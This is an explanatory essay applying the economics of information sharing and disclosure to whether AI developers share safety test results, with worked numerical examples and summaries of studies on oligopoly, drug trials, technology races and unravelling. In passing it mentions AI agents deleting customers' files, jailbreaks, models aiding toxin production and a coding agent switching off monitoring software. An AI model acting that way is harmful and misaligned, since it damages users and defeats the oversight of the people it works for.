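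A partial repair may reduce risk less than it seems to, because sharing the test result also makes the rival more likely to win. Suppose an accident can happen only if the rival wins, and that an unrepaired agent would then cause one 20% of the time. If the sender withholds the result, the rival wins with probability 0.3 and the overall risk of an accident is 6%. If the sender shares it, the rival wins with probability 0.5. A repair that cut the agent's risk from 20% to 12% would then leave the overall risk at 6%. The repair would have to bring the agent's risk below 2% for the overall risk to fall by more than 5 percentage points.

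### Results about one firm and results about the whole market

Economists studied a commercial version of this problem in the 1980s. They looked at oligopolies, markets with few sellers, in which each firm learns something about costs or demand and can share it with competitors before they all set their output or prices. Their results seemed to conflict. According to Kirby (1988), Vives (1984) found that a firm's incentive to share depends on whether firms compete in quantity or price, whether their goods are substitutes or complements, and how much the goods differ.

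A small example shows why. Two firms sell similar goods, and each has a unit cost of 30. If they compete in quantity, the market price is 120 minus their total output. If they compete in price, each firm's sales are 60 minus its own price plus half the other's price. One firm will privately learn either that its own unit cost is really 15 or 45, or that demand (the 120 or the 60) is a quarter higher or lower than expected. The two outcomes are equally likely in each case. The firm decides whether to share the news before learning it. The table gives its average profit.

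| What the firm learns | Quantity, kept secret | Quantity, shared | Price, kept secret | Price, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own cost | 956 | 1,000 | 956 | 949 |
| Demand in the whole market | 1,125 | 1,000 | 956 | 1,000 |

When firms compete in quantity, each produces less if it expects its rival to sell a lot. A firm with low costs therefore wants its rival to know that its costs are low. Revealing high costs leads the rival to produce more, but the firm then has few sales to lose, so sharing cost information raises its profit on average. A firm keeps news of strong demand to itself, because the rival would respond by producing more just when there is most to earn.

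Both answers reverse when firms compete on price. If a rival learns that the firm's costs are low, it expects the firm to charge a low price and cuts its own price, which hurts the firm when its sales are highest. If the rival instead learns that demand is strong, it raises its price, which helps the firm.

In classic work on information sharing, Gal-Or (1985) and Vives found that firms competing on quantity withhold what they know about market demand. Gal-Or (1986) found that firms share what they know about their own costs when they compete on quantity and conceal it when they compete on price. Raith (1996) later fitted nearly all the earlier models into a single model and found that a few simple principles explain their seemingly inconclusive results.

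A jailbreak that works on every company's models is like news about demand because it affects the whole market, while a finding that one developer needs three more months to repair its safeguards is closer to news about that firm's own costs. Many safety test results fall in between. *Information sharing in oligopoly* models such cases by giving each firm its own random shock and allowing the shocks to be correlated. Here, the correlation would represent the chance that a flaw in one developer's model is also in another's.

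The table does not give a prediction for AI developers, because they compete on both quantity and price. They build computing capacity long in advance, which resembles choosing a quantity, and they can change subscription prices at short notice. It is still useful to ask how the rival will react, and whether that reaction will come when the sender has most to gain or lose.

The models also leave out the main reason to share a safety result, which is that a rival could use it to repair its own product and prevent accidents that would hurt the sender or the public. The rival in these models can only change its output or price. Including repairs and accidents would strengthen the case for sharing in all four versions.

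The case is weakened by a second difference, which is that the firm in the example decides whether to share before it knows its costs, while an AI developer that finds a flaw and then considers whether to tell anyone decides afterward. Under quantity competition, once the firm learns that its cost is 45, it would rather keep quiet, because it earns 506 if the rival doesn't know the cost and 400 if the rival does. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) points out that the classic models ignore whether firms would report truthfully after learning their information, and finds that firms which already know their private costs cannot communicate anything informative.

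Firms may also withhold information when sharing it would profit both. According to Kirby, Vives found that two firms selling substitutes and competing in quantity may earn more if they pool information, but neither will do so without enforcement. Ordinary commercial competition creates this prisoner's dilemma, even when sharing carries no embarrassment or legal risk.

One way to discourage free-riding is to share pooled results only with developers that contribute. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) models this rule and finds that sharing becomes easier to sustain as the number of firms grows, because a firm left out misses more information. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, a warning reaches everyone, and larger groups are less likely to produce one. Restricting access has a drawback for safety, since the developer that receives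 no warnings may be the one most likely to cause an accident.

### Hidden dead ends

A developer that reports a failed method saves its rivals the trouble of trying it. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, working paper 2013, revised journal version 2016) models two firms that have reason to withhold such reports from each other. Both begin on a risky line of research, which leads either to a valuable drug or to nothing. A second line offers a smaller but certain payoff. Each firm can see the other's successes, because successes lead to patents, but not its failures or which line it is pursuing.

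A firm that finds the risky line of research to be a dead end switches to the safe one without telling its rival. If it announced the failure, the rival would switch at once too and compete for the smaller prize. Because it stays quiet, the rival keeps spending money on research that cannot succeed.

There is a second, less obvious loss. If the risky line is good, a rival's silence means only that the rival hasn't finished. If the line is a dead end, silence may also mean that the rival found out and left. A firm that hears nothing therefore grows more pessimistic. Let μ be its initial belief that the line is good and λ the rate at which its rival makes discoveries. After time t with no news and no discovery of its own, its belief is

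μ / (1 + (1 − μ)λt).

Akcigit and Liu give an example based on figures from the drug industry. The slower firm initially sees a 17% chance that the risky line of research is good, and its rival's rate of discovery is 6.5% a month. After 36 months without news from the rival, the slower firm puts the chance at about 6% and gives up on the risky line, even though it may still be good.

In that example, the firms together put 14.9 years of work into risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared everything. The cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million.

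Surprisingly, firms hide their dead ends even if the safe line of research is worth only $1 more than it costs. They do this to avoid competing for that dollar, and the total value of the research falls by $19.3 million, or 12%. Without this second prize, a firm would lose nothing by reporting a failure.

Because the motive is small, a small payment can overcome it. Akcigit and Liu describe a scheme in which a firm that reports a dead end receives money from its competitor through an intermediary. With $1 at stake on the safe line, 50 cents for the slower firm and 20 cents for the faster one would be enough. With $10 million at stake, the payments rise to $4.7 million and $1.8 million. Akcigit and Liu do not present the scheme as practical, because it requires proof that the dead end is real and the payments depend on details of the model.

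The developer that drops its faulty training method is in a similar position. It has moved to another method and may not want its rival to follow. But a dead end in the drug model earns nothing, so a firm that stays on it loses only time and money. A dangerous training method can produce an agent that sells well until something goes wrong. The rival might never notice the fault, and a developer that stayed silent would then still be exposed to the accident that would cost it 400. Avoiding that accident gives the developer a reason to report the fault, and a drug company with an ineffective compound has no equivalent reason.

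### How drug companies respond to a rival's failure

These arguments depend on companies learning from each other's failures and changing course. Drug trials are a good place to check this, because companies must register them and usually announce when a project ends. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) tracks 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each a drug under development for one disease. All had reached phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works.

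Krieger measured how often companies dropped a project within two quarters of a competitor's failure, and compared this with the rate for projects of the same age, for the same disease, without such news.

| The competitor's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies drop their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same biological mechanism | Up 17% |
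| Same disease, different biological mechanism | No significant change on average |

In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics cited the failure when it stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that worked the same way. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Companies might have dropped their projects because they found the same problem independently. Krieger's evidence makes this less likely, since the rate of dropped projects did not rise in the three quarters before the competitor's announcement, and the results were similar for projects too young to have finished their own trials. The average project has only a 1.2% chance of being dropped each quarter, so doubling that rate still leaves most projects running.

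A competitor's failure also reduces competition, which should encourage the remaining companies to continue. Krieger found this effect only in markets with few competitors, where companies became more likely to continue developing their own drugs after a competitor's drug with a different mechanism failed. Elsewhere, what companies learned about the technology outweighed the prospect of a larger market share.

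Krieger roughly estimates that if companies had not learned from these failures, they would have continued phase II projects for another 1,683 quarters in total, at a cost of more than $2 billion. The estimate doesn't show that every decision to stop was wise, but it suggests how much a company's failures can be worth to its competitors, and why the company might prefer to hide them if the law allowed.

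The leading AI developers sell similar products and build them in similar ways, much like drug companies working on the same disease with the same mechanism. If the comparison holds, a rival would respond strongly to news of a failed training method. There are two reasons to expect a weaker response. An AI developer can often repair a flawed model, whereas a company whose drug doesn't work usually has to abandon it. Krieger also asks how informative a failure is when a product combines many technologies, as self-driving cars do. A large AI model is probably such a product, so a rival may not know which component caused the failure.

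Timing also affects the response. Companies with drugs in phase III, the final stage of trials, did not react to other companies' phase II failures, presumably because they trusted their own evidence more. Similarly, a developer about to launch an agent that has passed the developer's own tests may ignore a warning it would have acted on six months earlier.

### When a result reveals who is ahead

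A finding that a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack is both a safety warning and proof of the model's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study what happens when states racing to build a dangerous technology learn each other's capabilities. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, framed the same problem as a race for AI.

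Each state has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus s. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, and a measure that Emery-Xu and colleagues call "decisiveness" sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η, or "enmity", is what a state loses when its rival wins. After a disaster, both get 0.

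Suppose that decisiveness is so high that the smallest lead settles the race, and that both states know the gap between their capabilities. The leader then takes as much care as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. Its safety level is gap/η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9 and the gap is 0.09, safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. The chance falls to 50% with a gap of 0.45, and to zero with a gap of 0.9 or more.

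Revealing capabilities can increase or reduce the danger. If two states learn that their capabilities are close, they cut corners to win. If they learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain by rushing, and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which gamble because they expect to be behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In one of their numerical examples, private knowledge becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

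Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with Cold War episodes. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme until Sputnik went up in October 1957. Learning that the Soviets were slightly ahead made it hurry, and it launched its own satellite in January 1958. In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his arsenal, hoping the Americans would give up, but the Americans had no proof of the gap and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The researchers chose one case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (public or private), so the cases illustrate the theory but do not test it.

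In the coding-agent example, the effect on the sender depends on how far behind the rival is. A distant rival may conclude that it cannot catch up and switch to another product, which would raise the sender's chance of winning. A close rival that learns of the three-month delay may shorten its own testing. Suppose the shared repair lowers the accident probability by 7 percentage points but the rival's shorter testing raises it by 3. The net reduction of 4 points is worth 16 to the sender, less than the 20 it loses by sharing, so it withholds the repair even though sharing would make everyone safer. If it could send the repair without revealing the delay, the full 7-point reduction would be worth 28, and it would share.

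Companies are probably less hostile to each other than rival states are, which should make them more careful. With a gap of 0.09, lowering η from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.3. But the basic model assumes that only the winner uses the technology, whereas several developers release AI models and any of them could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other.

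A leader might also ask for something in return for sharing. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader gives it other technical discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. A developer could similarly offer its safety repairs to a rival that promised not to release unsupervised agents, and the rival's restraint would make up for some of the 20 the developer loses by sharing. However, an agreement between companies to keep a product off the market might breach antitrust law.

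## Whether customers and investors can infer bad results from silence

Customers and investors mostly use test results to decide what to pay for the model or for a share of the company, whereas a rival can use them to change its own product. If customers and investors assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad result, they will pay it less, so a developer with a mediocre result may disclose it to keep them from assuming something worse. Economists call this process *unravelling*. If it worked perfectly, developers would disclose every result voluntarily.

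### How silence unravels

As an illustration, suppose each developer has a test result between 0 and 1 that measures its model's safety, with every value equally likely. Buyers see the result only if the developer discloses it, and they pay a price equal to the safety they expect.

If every developer stayed silent, buyers would expect average safety and pay 0.5 for any model. A developer with a result of 0.8 could get 0.8 by disclosing it, so it and every other developer above 0.5 would disclose. The silent developers would then all be below 0.5, and buyers would pay them only 0.25. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 would now disclose, the price of a silent developer's model would fall to 0.125, and so on. The process ends only when that price reaches 0. At any higher price t, the silent developers would be those with results below t, whose results average t/2, so buyers would be paying too much.

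Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but can be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The reasoning holds even if the seller has no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data and chooses which to report.

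The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Buyers can verify the result.
- Disclosure is free.
- Buyers know that the developer has a result.
- Buyers draw the right inference from silence and adjust what they pay.

### If buyers cannot verify the result

If buyers cannot check safety scores, every developer can claim a high one, so buyers have reason to ignore the claims and pay 0.5 for any model.

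Grossman suggests a warranty as a substitute for disclosure. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can tell if it breaks down, so if a seller refuses to cover breakdowns, buyers can infer that the car is bad. An AI developer could promise to compensate customers if its agent deletes their files. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. The chance that an agent deletes files also depends on what the customer asks it to do and what access it has, so a developer with a safe agent might still refuse to cover the loss.

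Even verifiable results can mislead if the developer chooses which ones to report. Milgrom notes that his basic model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers buyers who can take in only a few results, and finds that the salesman reports the best ones. Suppose a developer runs ten tests with independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and reports its top three scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A sceptical buyer infers that the other seven are below 0.7 and expects them to average 0.35, which gives an expected average of about 0.49 for all ten. But the buyer cannot distinguish this developer from one with the same top three scores and seven zeros.

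### If disclosure is costly

Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, d, to the model. This cost might include an outside check of the result and any help that the result gives to competitors. In the Stanford University lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith gives the condition for a developer to be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If this developer's result is t, it gets t − d by disclosing and t/2, the average result of the silent developers, by staying silent. These are equal when t = 2d.

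With a disclosure cost of 0.1, every developer with a result below 0.2 stays silent and gets 0.1. A developer with a result of 0.15 would get only 0.05 after paying to disclose. With a cost of 0.25, half of all developers stay silent, and with a cost of 0.5 or more, they all do.

If the disclosure cost d is the same for every developer, buyers can still infer that a silent developer's result is below 2d. They can infer less if costs differ and only the developer knows its own, as *Random Disclosure Costs* assumes. For example, a developer with a safe AI model may stay silent because disclosing its result would reveal a valuable training method. Under some conditions, the paper's game has one equilibrium in which every firm discloses and another in which some do not. *Random Disclosure Costs* shows that when both exist, the full-disclosure equilibrium fails a standard test of whether some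 firms could credibly explain their silence to investors.

Disclosure may not increase as buyers value safety more. If they valued it twice as much and the cost stayed at 0.1, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. But if the cost also doubled, perhaps because the information had become more useful to rivals, the threshold would stay at 0.2.

The age of a result matters too, since a developer may have retrained its model after testing it. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people whose observations were accurate when made but become outdated as the thing they observed changes. If certification costs anything, only people with sufficiently recent observations pay for it. A silent developer might therefore have an old result rather than a bad one.

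### If buyers don't know whether there is a result

A developer can also stay silent because it has no result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) study how this possibility protects managers who are hiding bad news. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call the protection a "benefit of doubt".

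Let q be the probability that a developer has a result, and assume that disclosure is free. Developers without a result make up a share 1 − q of the total, and their models have an average safety of 1/2. Developers that hide a result below some threshold t make up a share qt, and their average is t/2. The price of a silent developer's model is the average over both groups:

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / (1 − q + qt)

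A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this price equals t. Rearranging gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

| Chance that a developer has a result | Developers hide results below | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
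|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, fewer developers can hide bad results, and silence becomes stronger evidence that a developer is hiding one. But the threshold below which developers can hide their results falls slowly. Even when 96% of developers have a test result, those whose results are in the worst sixth of the range can still hide them.

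If buyers learn that a silent developer ran a test, they can no longer assume that it may have no result to share. Suppose q is 0.75 and a developer with a result of 0.3 stays silent, so buyers pay 0.33 for its model. An outside evaluator then confirms that the model was tested. Buyers now know that the result is below 0.33, and would pay only the average of the results in that range, 0.17. The developer does better to disclose its 0.3, and the same reasoning then lowers the price for any developer that stays silent after a confirmed test, until unravelling is complete. An evaluator whose contract forbids publishing results could still create this pressure if it were free to confirm that the test took place. The pressure applies only to tests that developers have run, and they might respond by running fewer.

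Bad news from other sources can have a similar effect. If a journalist reports a serious jailbreak and buyers cut what they will pay for a silent developer's model to 0.2, a developer whose test results would justify a price of 0.3 gains by disclosing them. Jung and Kwon note that a manager who responds to bad news by showing that things are less bad than investors feared may reveal that the company had been withholding information.

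Smith suggests using the cost model when managers clearly have the information, and the uncertainty model when investors can't tell whether they do, as with drug trials that produce results at unknown times. Both models probably apply to large AI developers. Their system cards show that they test whether their AI systems can help with biological weapons, so if a card omits that result, buyers should ask why. Buyers have less reason to assume that a developer has checked whether its coding agent switches off monitoring software.

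### If buyers misread silence or cannot adjust what they pay

Unravelling also fails if buyers are too trusting. Suppose they always pay 0.4 for a silent developer's model. Developers below 0.4 will stay silent, and since their average safety is 0.2, buyers will pay on average twice what the models are worth to them. *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) reports that people in earlier experiments were not suspicious enough of silence.

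Buyers may interpret silence correctly but have too few options to punish it. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can respond to vagueness by buying a little less. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers with a limited set of actions, such as whether to buy at a fixed price. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a company will subscribe to a model only if it expects a score of at least 0.6. Every developer above 0.2 could truthfully state that its model scores at least 0.2. Their average score is 0.6, so the company subscribes, and a developer with 0.25 gets the same price as one with 0.95. In another equilibrium, the company assumes the worst and subscribes only to models that are proven to score at least 0.6. However, *Withholding Verifiable Information* warns that voluntary disclosure can leave many low-quality sellers indistinguishable from high-quality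 ones, considerably harming the buyer.

The standard models may also err in the opposite direction, since Smith reports that company managers disclose bad news to investors more often than the models can explain. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but managers may also worry that investors will sue them for delaying bad news or stop trusting them.

### When competition encourages disclosure, and when it doesn't

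A rival's disclosure can force a developer to disclose. For example, two developers might charge the same fixed price to a hospital that will choose whichever model it expects to be safer. One developer discloses a result of 0.6, and the hospital would rate the other at 0.33 if it stayed silent. If the other developer has a result of 0.7, it must disclose to win the contract. If it has 0.5, it loses either way and has no reason to disclose. The rival's disclosure can still put pressure on the silent developer if it describes a test that any competent developer would run, because buyers then become more confident that the silent developer has a result.

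If developers can change their prices, a developer may stay silent to avoid looking too similar to its rival. *Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) shows that competition can undermine full disclosure even when disclosure is free, and that this may explain why only high-quality firms disclose. Hotz and Xiao find that even a firm with a high-quality product may stay silent, because better-informed customers respond more to price differences, which makes firms compete harder on price.

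A small example shows how this can happen. Two developers compete for 100 customers, who already know that one developer's model is perfectly safe, with a score of 1. The customers value a perfectly safe model at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, and each values a model half as safe at half as much. Serving them costs the developers nothing. The table gives the equilibrium prices for different customer beliefs about the safety of the second developer's model.

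| Safety that buyers expect of the second model | Price of the perfectly safe model | Price of the second model | Second developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $421 | $42 | $1,108 |
| 0.5 | $286 | $71 | $2,041 |
| 0.9 | $65 | $29 | $937 |

A second developer with a result of 0.9 would earn less than half as much by proving it as it would if buyers believed the result was 0.5. If its result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which it discloses only results between about 0.49 and 0.65. Buyers then assume that a silent developer's result is 0.49, which is correct on average because the developer stays silent when its model is very safe as well as when it is unsafe. If buyers instead assumed that a silent developer's model was completely unsafe, the developer would still disclose every result. AI models also differ in many ways besides safety,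 so this motive for silence is probably weaker than in the example.

Disclosure can also soften price competition. In Canidio and Gall's *The value of public information in vertically differentiated markets*, information about quality tends to make products look less alike to buyers, so sellers compete less on price. If buyers expect both models to have a safety of 0.5, the developers in the example undercut each other until both prices reach zero. If test results then reveal scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the developers earn about $17,900 and $1,500. Even the developer of the less safe model gains, which gives the industry a reason to organise testing together. Customers may lose from the higher prices, and *Information Provision Under Vertical Differentiation* raises this as a doubt about consumer-driven certification.

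When disclosure is costly, competition may also discourage it. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, find that two competing firms disclose less than the same firms would if they formed a cartel. The competitors disclose less than would be best for consumers but more than would maximize total surplus, which also counts profits and disclosure costs. Guo and Zhao (2009), in *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction*, likewise find that competing firms reveal less than a monopolist. They also find that a firm that decides first reveals less than it would if both firms decided at once.

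A silent company may be signaling its quality through its prices instead. Janssen and Roy (2011), in *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition*, argue that price signaling and competition together explain why firms rarely disclose quality voluntarily. A high price can be a convincing signal of quality if a firm with a poor product would earn more by charging less and selling more.

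Firms cannot hide information by staying silent if competitors can disclose it. *Horizontal Product Differentiation* studies product features on which customers' tastes differ, and finds that full disclosure is almost always the only equilibrium if firms can advertise each other's features and announce their prices at the same time. AI developers can test a rival's model once it is on sale and publish the results, but this doesn't help anyone who needs the information before release.

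### An experiment with AI systems of hidden quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how well people choose between AI systems when they know little about the systems' quality. They recruited 330 people online, who each decided whether ten skin images showed cancer, whether to approve ten loans and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents.

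Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which economists call "lemons", 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants were not told how many. With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, because the accuracy test did not detect their poor training data. Erlei and colleagues used full disclosure only in the market with nine lemons. Participants there also saw the quality of the training data and could identify the one good system.

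The table compares the partial-disclosure groups with the no-disclosure groups. The design determines the values in the middle columns, and the last column shows the measured gain for each set of ten decisions.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is right | Extra coins with partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
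| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Seeing the scores did not lead participants to delegate significantly more often, but it helped them choose better systems when they delegated. The scores helped less as lemons became more common. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so in the market with nine lemons, people would usually do better not to delegate, even to systems with high scores.

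Full disclosure added 91.4 coins per ten decisions in that market. Participants could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned about 20% less than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI may explain why participants didn't delegate more.

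Without disclosure, participants in the experiment overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not significantly improve with experience. This casts doubt on the assumption that buyers draw the right inferences, although the experiment did not test unravelling itself, because prices were fixed and the simulated sellers could not choose what to disclose. A buyer who underestimates the number of bad products will tend to overpay a silent seller. Professional investors and large corporate customers might do better, since they have more money at stake and can hire experts.

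### Harm to people outside the sale

Unravelling depends on buyers paying less for a model they think is unsafe. Grossman defines quality by the characteristics that benefit the consumer, but a model that refuses to help make a toxin protects people who may never use it. A customer who wants help with spreadsheets may not pay more for that protection. If buyers pay nothing extra for it, a developer loses nothing by hiding a bad result, even if all four assumptions hold.

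Some buyers care about harm to strangers, or at least about the scandal if a supplier's model causes a disaster. Let w be the fraction of a model's safety to others that buyers are willing to pay for. A developer with result t and disclosure cost d is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when wt − d = wt/2, so the threshold becomes 2d/w. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, developers hide results below 0.2 if w is 1 and below 0.4 if w is 0.5. If w is 0.2 or less, no developer discloses. If disclosure were free, full unravelling would return for any w above zero, but disclosing a dangerous capability usually has a cost.

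Legal liability can raise w by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders, which gives investors a financial reason to care about that harm. But a company can pay only what it has, so investors in a small start-up have no financial reason to distinguish an accident that would bankrupt the company from an equally likely one that would do far more harm.

Even complete disclosure to buyers might not protect outsiders. Customers who learn that a model could help someone make a toxin may still pay full price for it because it does their own work well.

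## How disclosure rules change what developers test

A developer that never runs a test has no result to disclose. In the models of silence discussed so far, luck determines which developers have results. In practice, developers choose whether to test, knowing what they will have to disclose. A rule that requires them to disclose every result can therefore leave buyers knowing less, because it gives developers a reason not to test.

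### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Suppose again that a model's safety is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. This time, the developer doesn't know its model's safety unless it pays k for a test.

Under compulsory disclosure, a developer that tests must publish the result. Buyers then pay 0.9 or 0.1 for its model, so it earns 1/2 on average, minus the test's cost k. If it doesn't test, buyers still pay 1/2, because they know it would have had to publish any result and so isn't hiding one. Testing therefore lowers the developer's expected profit by k, and no developer tests, however small k is.

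When disclosure is voluntary and nobody tests, buyers pay 1/2 for a silent developer's model. A developer that then tests in secret will disclose a result above 1/2, and these results average 3/4. It will hide a result below 1/2 and still get 1/2. Its expected price is 5/8, or 1/8 more than without the test, so it tests if the cost of testing, k, is below 1/8.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is compulsory. When disclosure is voluntary and tests are cheap, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result. A duty to disclose removes this suspicion, so the seller is no longer under pressure to test.

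Voluntary disclosure can also produce too much testing. As more developers test, the price of a model with no disclosed results falls, so the value of a test rises from 1/8 when nobody else tests to 1/2 when everybody does. In *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Golding (1982) uses these figures to work out which outcomes are stable.

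| Cost of a test | Stable outcomes under voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|
| Below 1/8 | Every developer tests |
| Between 1/8 and 1/2 | Every developer tests, or none does |
| Above 1/2 | No developer tests |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what buyers expect. If a test costs 0.2 and more than about 66% of developers already test, the rest will want to test too. If fewer do, those that test will stop. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) finds a similar split when an intermediary sells the tests. The intermediary can set a fee that takes nearly all of a seller's expected gain, but the same fee also allows an equilibrium in which the market treats silence as "no news" and nobody buys a test.

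Less testing isn't always a loss. The tests in this example don't make any model safer, and they leave the average price at 1/2. If each test costs 0.3 and every developer buys one, developers net 0.2 on average instead of the 0.5 they would get without testing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes such "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise the value of what is sold. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to investigate, and that sellers should have to disclose.

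All of this assumes that the authorities can enforce a duty to disclose. A developer could test in secret, dislike the result and claim that it never tested. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that the state can at least sometimes find out, because it can compel testimony under oath. Private auditors in the paper's model can't find out whether a firm has tested, so a firm that hasn't tested has no way to prove it.

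### When customers can act on the result

Polinsky and Shavell study firms that set their own prices and customers who decide whether to buy. Under these conditions, a duty to disclose weakens firms' incentive to test but doesn't remove it.

Suppose a coding agent costs nothing to run, and ten million customers value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10. The agent either does no damage or does an average of $6 of damage to each customer, for example by deleting files. The two cases are equally likely, so without a test customers expect $3 of damage.

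| Damage that customers expect | Best price | Buyers | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.00 | 5 million | $25 million |
| $3 | $3.50 | 3.5 million | $12.25 million |
| $6 | $2.00 | 2 million | $4 million |

A developer that tests and must disclose makes $14.5 million on average. The test is worth $2.25 million to the developer because it can set its price based on the result. Customers gain about $1.1 million because more of them buy when the agent is safe and fewer buy when it is dangerous. If the test costs $3 million, the developer won't run it, although it is worth about $3.4 million to the developer and its customers combined.

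If disclosure is voluntary and nobody else tests, a secret test is worth $6.4 million to a developer, because it can hide a bad result and still make $12.25 million. The developer therefore tests. Once customers expect every developer to test, they treat silence as a sign of a bad result, which leads developers to disclose every result, a process called unravelling. In this example, letting developers withhold results leaves customers better informed than requiring disclosure would.

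This good outcome depends on every developer having the same testing cost. In Polinsky and Shavell's model the costs differ, so some firms don't test and unravelling is incomplete. Customers then buy too much from firms that hide a danger, and may buy too little from firms that haven't tested. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, but say they found no appealing way to describe when each one is better.

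These models also assume that each firm has a different product, so one firm's test result gives no information about another's product. But AI systems from different developers often have the same weaknesses. If every developer must publish the attacks it finds, each has an extra reason to leave the search to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

Developers also have less reason to test under either rule when the danger falls on third parties. If buyers pay for only a fifth of a model's safety, a secret test in the first example is worth 1/40 instead of 1/8.

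### When a test lets someone fix the fault

Developers test partly to find faults they can repair, and this can restore the incentive to test that a duty to disclose takes away. In the example with safety between 0 and 1, a test that finds safety below 1/2 might also show the developer how to raise it to 1/2 at no further cost. Average safety after testing would then be 5/8. A developer that must disclose its final model's safety would test if k is below 1/8, which is exactly when the repair is worth the cost of finding the fault.

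Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain that Shavell reached this result for buyers and sellers who start with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat doubt that the two sides usually do. Their example is a house owner who suspects there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. An AI developer may similarly suspect a problem, perhaps because its agent did something odd during training.

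Suppose that half of all developers suspect a serious fault and expect their models' safety to be 0.3, while the other half expect 0.7. Buyers can't tell them apart and pay 0.5 for an untested model. A test costs 0.25 and would let a developer that suspects a fault repair its model, raising its expected safety by 0.4. That would be a net gain of 0.15 for society, but the developer would end up with 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 it gets without testing, when buyers can't distinguish it from safer developers. The other developers have nothing to repair and would also net 0.45, so they don't test either.

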